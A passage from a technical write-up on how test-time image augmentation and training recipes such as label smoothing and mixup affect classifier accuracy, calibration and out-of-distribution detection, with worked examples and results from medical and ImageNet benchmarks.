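| Small convolutional network | 88.1, −28.6 | 75.7, −2.4 | 94.5, −14.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0, −31.6 | 74.2, +1.6 | 95.7, −10.0 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. Only ResNet-18 on skin lesions improved, classifying about 32 more of the 2,005 test images correctly. Replacing the average with a majority vote, or giving confident views more weight, made little difference.

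### Why more views did not repair the loss

The loss was largest with a single transformed view. On PathMNIST, ResNet-18 lost about 43 points with one view, and averaging 50 views recovered only about 11 of them. On BloodMNIST, it lost 21.1 points with one view, 9.2 with ten and 10.0 with 50. These figures show a partial recovery that soon stops, although the paper's abstract describes the damage as growing with the number of views.

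This pattern suggests bias rather than noise. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.80 on the original image, and that on transformed views this probability varies randomly around some average with a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Average probability of the correct class over transformed views | Chance of an error with one view | Chance of an error with 50 views |
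|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 31% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 69% | Above 99.9% |

Averaging removes the random variation between views, which corrects the prediction for the image in the first row. In the second row, the transforms shift the prediction towards the wrong class on average, so adding views only makes the error more certain. On a dataset containing both kinds of image, accuracy would partly recover as views are added and then level off.

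### Batch normalisation as the proposed cause

Medeiros attributes the bias mainly to batch normalisation, a step inside both convolutional networks that rescales each activation a:

output = γ(a − m)/s + β

Here m and s are the activation's mean and standard deviation, which the network estimates during training and then stores. The network also learns the constants γ and β. These networks trained on unaugmented images, so the stored m and s may be wrong for transformed images.

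Suppose the mean m is 5 and the standard deviation s is 2, and an image produces an activation of 7, one standard deviation above the mean. If blur lowers this activation by 2 on every image, the blurred copy's activation is 5, and the next layer receives an average value. Re-estimating m on blurred images gives 3, which puts the copy back at one standard deviation above the mean. But if a crop has removed the distinctive part of a cell, re-estimating the mean cannot recover it.

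The follow-up tests only partly support this explanation. Medeiros first added the original image to the average. With one transformed view, this cut ResNet-18's loss on BloodMNIST from 21.1 points to 2.6, and the small convolutional network's loss on PathMNIST from 37.0 to 8.6. The benefit shrank with more views, because the original's weight falls from a half with one transformed view to one eleventh with ten. ResNet-18 still lost 7.2 points on BloodMNIST with ten views. Re-estimating the batch statistics on transformed test images reduced that loss to 1.3 points, but the same correction made results worse on PathMNIST, where the damage had been greatest.

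Other results also suggest that batch normalisation isn't the whole cause. Logistic regression and the fully connected network don't use it, yet they lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on BloodMNIST. Colour changes and blur did less harm than flips, rotations and crops, with ResNet-18 reaching 90.1% and 88.1% respectively on BloodMNIST with 25 views. A flip doesn't change the mean or spread of the pixel values, but a brightness change does, so a simple mismatch in statistics would not predict this order. The networks may never have learned to recognise flipped or rotated cells. Training them on the same transforms would test this, but the paper does not include that experiment.

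Re-estimating the statistics makes each image's outlier score depend on other test images, a drawback it shares with test-time adaptation. Keeping separate statistics for clean and augmented images during training is also an unreliable remedy. *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms* (2020) found that this often lowered performance, although it helped when the augmentations were weak.

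### Calibration, and what the damage could do to the score gap

Medeiros also measured expected calibration error (ECE), which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of similarly confident predictions, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Augmentation reduced ECE from 0.196 to 0.039 for ResNet-18 on DermaMNIST, the combination where accuracy improved, but raised it from 0.011 to 0.136 for the small convolutional network on BloodMNIST.

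The second result gives only a range for the network's average confidence. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If the ECE of 0.136 applies to 50 views, where accuracy was 79.8%, average confidence was between 66.2% and 93.4%. On the original images it was between 93.4% and 95.6%. The familiar images' mean MSP may therefore have hardly changed or fallen by almost 30 percentage points.

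None of these experiments included outliers, so the transforms' effect on detection can only be inferred. If familiar images' mean MSP fell from 0.94 to 0.70 and outliers' mean started at 0.60, the gap would widen only if the outliers' mean fell below 0.36. Outliers have less room to fall than familiar images because MSP can't go below 0.125 with eight classes.

The effect on label disagreement is easier to bound. Let a be the share of familiar images whose predicted class changes and b the share of outliers whose class changes. A score that records only this change, with ties counted as half, has

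AUROC = ½ + (b − a)/2

ResNet-18 lost 31.6 points of accuracy on PathMNIST, so averaging must have changed the predicted class for at least 31.6% of familiar images. Even if it changed the class for every outlier, AUROC could be at most 84.2%. If it changed the class for half of them, AUROC could be at most 59.2%.

Medeiros expects these losses to be smaller at higher resolutions, since a 15-degree rotation changes a large share of the pixel values in a 28-pixel image. The models were trained from scratch, and the losses may also be smaller for pretrained networks, which might have more robust statistics. Medeiros recommends checking the transforms on held-out data for each model and dataset. An engineer building a detector can make this first check with familiar images alone.

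### Training methods that weaken detection

A network's training also affects how well it separates outliers when test images are not transformed. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) compared two generations of classifiers from torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks. The newer ResNet-50 is more accurate on ImageNet, at 80.92% against 76.18%, but the AUROC of its maximum logit is lower, at 72.84% against 83.02%.

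To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes and added the newer recipe's components one at a time. Erasing random patches and applying random image transforms had little effect on detection. Label smoothing and mixup, which also change the training labels, caused the harm. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Mixup, which MixDiff applies to test images, is used here during training. It blends images and their labels, so a blend might be labeled 70% dog and 30% cat.

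Both methods discourage very large top logits. Suppose they reduce the top logit by a share r_in on a familiar image and r_out on an outlier, and both logits are positive. The familiar image then ranks at least as high as the outlier only if

s_in × (1 − r_in)/(1 − r_out) ≥ s_out

where s_in and s_out are the two top logits before the reduction. Equal shares cancel out. But if the logits are 10 and 8 and fall by 30% and 10%, they become 7.0 and 7.2, so the outlier now looks more familiar. Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup did reduce the top logit by a larger share on familiar images.

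To remedy an existing network, AugDelete keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer, without label smoothing or mixup. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet, averaged over near and far outliers. NNGuide combines the energy score with similarity to the nearest training images.

| Score | Older ResNet-50 | Newer ResNet-50 | Newer, with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 |
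| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | 81.70 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 80.64 | 79.91 | 79.91 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | 77.54 |

AugDelete lowered accuracy by only 0.61 points, and a tenth of the training images was enough for most of the improvement. It can't help k-nearest neighbours, which uses only the features, because it leaves them unchanged. With the maximum logit, FPR95 (the share of familiar images flagged) fell from 84.75% to 63.11% but remained above the older network's 53.02%. Still, a gain of ten points of AUROC is much larger than any CoVer achieved on ResNet-50, though the outlier datasets were different. Retraining the last layer may therefore be worth trying before adding views.

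AugRevise is for training a new network. It drops label smoothing but keeps random erasing, the image transforms and mixup. It also adds a loss that pushes the top logits of blended images below those of unblended ones. The last step is to apply AugDelete. On the 200-class benchmark, the maximum logit's AUROC was 87.88%, compared with 87.00% for the older recipe and 82.78% for the newer one, and accuracy was also the highest of the three. On full ImageNet, AugRevise had a higher AUROC than the older ResNet-50, 84.77% to 83.02%, but its accuracy of 77.70% was below the newer network's.

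*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. The table shows four of these versions. AugMix combines altered versions of one image, AutoAugment applies a learned selection of transforms, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels.

| Training method | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
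|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |

The first three networks are almost equally accurate, but the mixup network is more than five points worse at detection. The best detector also depends on the training. In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the interaction between network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. A transform that helps a score on one network may therefore not help it on another with the same architecture but different training.

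Detection scores based on feature distances seem to be harmed less. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, mixup training lowered ODIN's AUROC by 20.95% but raised the AUROC of k-nearest neighbours by 2.54%.

### Training on the transforms used at inference

Training on flips or crops makes predictions on familiar images more stable under those transforms. Shanmugam and colleagues tested ImageNet networks trained with horizontal flips and random crops. That training may be why averaging over flips and crops improved the networks' accuracy. But it may also stabilise predictions on outliers, and a consistency score relies on those predictions being unstable. The table uses invented figures and the formula above to show the possibilities for label disagreement.

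| Effect of training on flips | Familiar images that change class | Outliers that change class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 20% | 40% | 60.0% |
| Only familiar images become stable | 2% | 40% | 69.0% |
| Both groups become stable | 2% | 5% | 51.5% |

Tack and colleagues found in contrastive experiments that training a network to ignore rotation hurt detection, while training it to treat rotated copies as different images helped. The table shows their results for other transforms. For comparison, the basic network had an AUROC of 87.9%.

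| Additional transform | AUROC, trained to ignore it | AUROC, trained to distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged image parts | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Erased patch | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 88.0 | 89.2 |

Learning to ignore a transform does not always harm detection. The basic network already learned to ignore crops and colour changes, and removing crops from its training lowered AUROC to 55.7%. But these networks are not ordinary classifiers, and the experiment did not measure how often outliers change class between views. To test this for a consistency score, researchers would have to train the same classifier with and without flips, then measure stability on both familiar images and outliers.

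### Which transforms preserve the class

A transform can change a classifier's prediction even when it preserves the image's true class, so knowledge of the subject is only a first step in choosing transforms. Much of the evidence below comes from transforms that researchers chose for training, rather than from tests of whether those transforms preserve the class.

A mirror flip normally preserves the class of a natural photograph. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) describes rotations of up to 30 degrees as helpful for most classification tasks. Larger rotations can reduce accuracy even when they don't change the class. In *GMR-Conv* (2025), a network without the paper's rotation-tolerant filters fell from 87.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 66.21% on rotated images. Crops and zooms can remove the evidence for a class. Shanmugam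 and colleagues found that crops helped a classifier recognise roses, whose petal texture survives, but harmed bougainvilleas, because some crops missed the white stamen. Zooming can also make a leatherback turtle harder to tell from a terrapin, since the two differ in size.

Digits and text tolerate fewer geometric changes. The survey calls flips potentially unsafe for them, and rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. For the house numbers in SVHN, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) removed rotations from training. It also removed horizontal shifts, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame can look like a 3. It kept vertical shifts and shears, as well as colour inversion, which doesn't change a digit's shape. Colour inversion was harmful in the endoscopy experiments of *TTA-OOD*, where colour carries more of the information.

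Researchers disagree somewhat about which transforms suit endoscopy images. *CAVE-Net* (2024), which classifies images from a swallowed camera capsule, uses rotations of up to 20 degrees. It also uses horizontal and vertical flips, on the grounds that these images have no fixed orientation. *A Graph-Augmented knowledge Distillation based Dual-Stream Vision Transformer with Region-Aware Attention* (2025) describes a more cautious set: horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees and mild changes of position and viewpoint. Neither choice is evidence that a flip is harmless in Kvasir, where it also moves the green inset.

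Histology slides have no natural upright position. *TAP-Path* (2026), which classifies 32 types of cancer, treats reflections, 90-degree rotations and mild changes of brightness or contrast as safe. It avoids strong recolouring because stain colour can carry diagnostic information. Yet PathMNIST, which also contains histology images, had the largest losses in Medeiros's experiments. This shows that a classifier can fail on changes that a pathologist would probably ignore, although the experiments don't isolate the effect of flips because they also used crops, blur and smaller rotations. Training can reduce the problem. Elphick, Yang and Turajlic (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, found that large pathology models trained on rotated images had more rotation-invariant features than those trained without them.

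Overhead images also lack a standard orientation. *Spatially Selective Self-Training for Unsupervised Building Change Detection* (2026), which detects new or altered buildings in pairs of such images, averages its output over four 90-degree rotations and their mirror images, after returning each output map to its original orientation. In a more direct test in *GMR-Conv*, every network's accuracy varied less across rotation angles on two overhead datasets than on CIFAR-10. Rotations are therefore fairly safe for familiar overhead images, but, as with flipped textures, outliers may also keep the same wrong label in every view.
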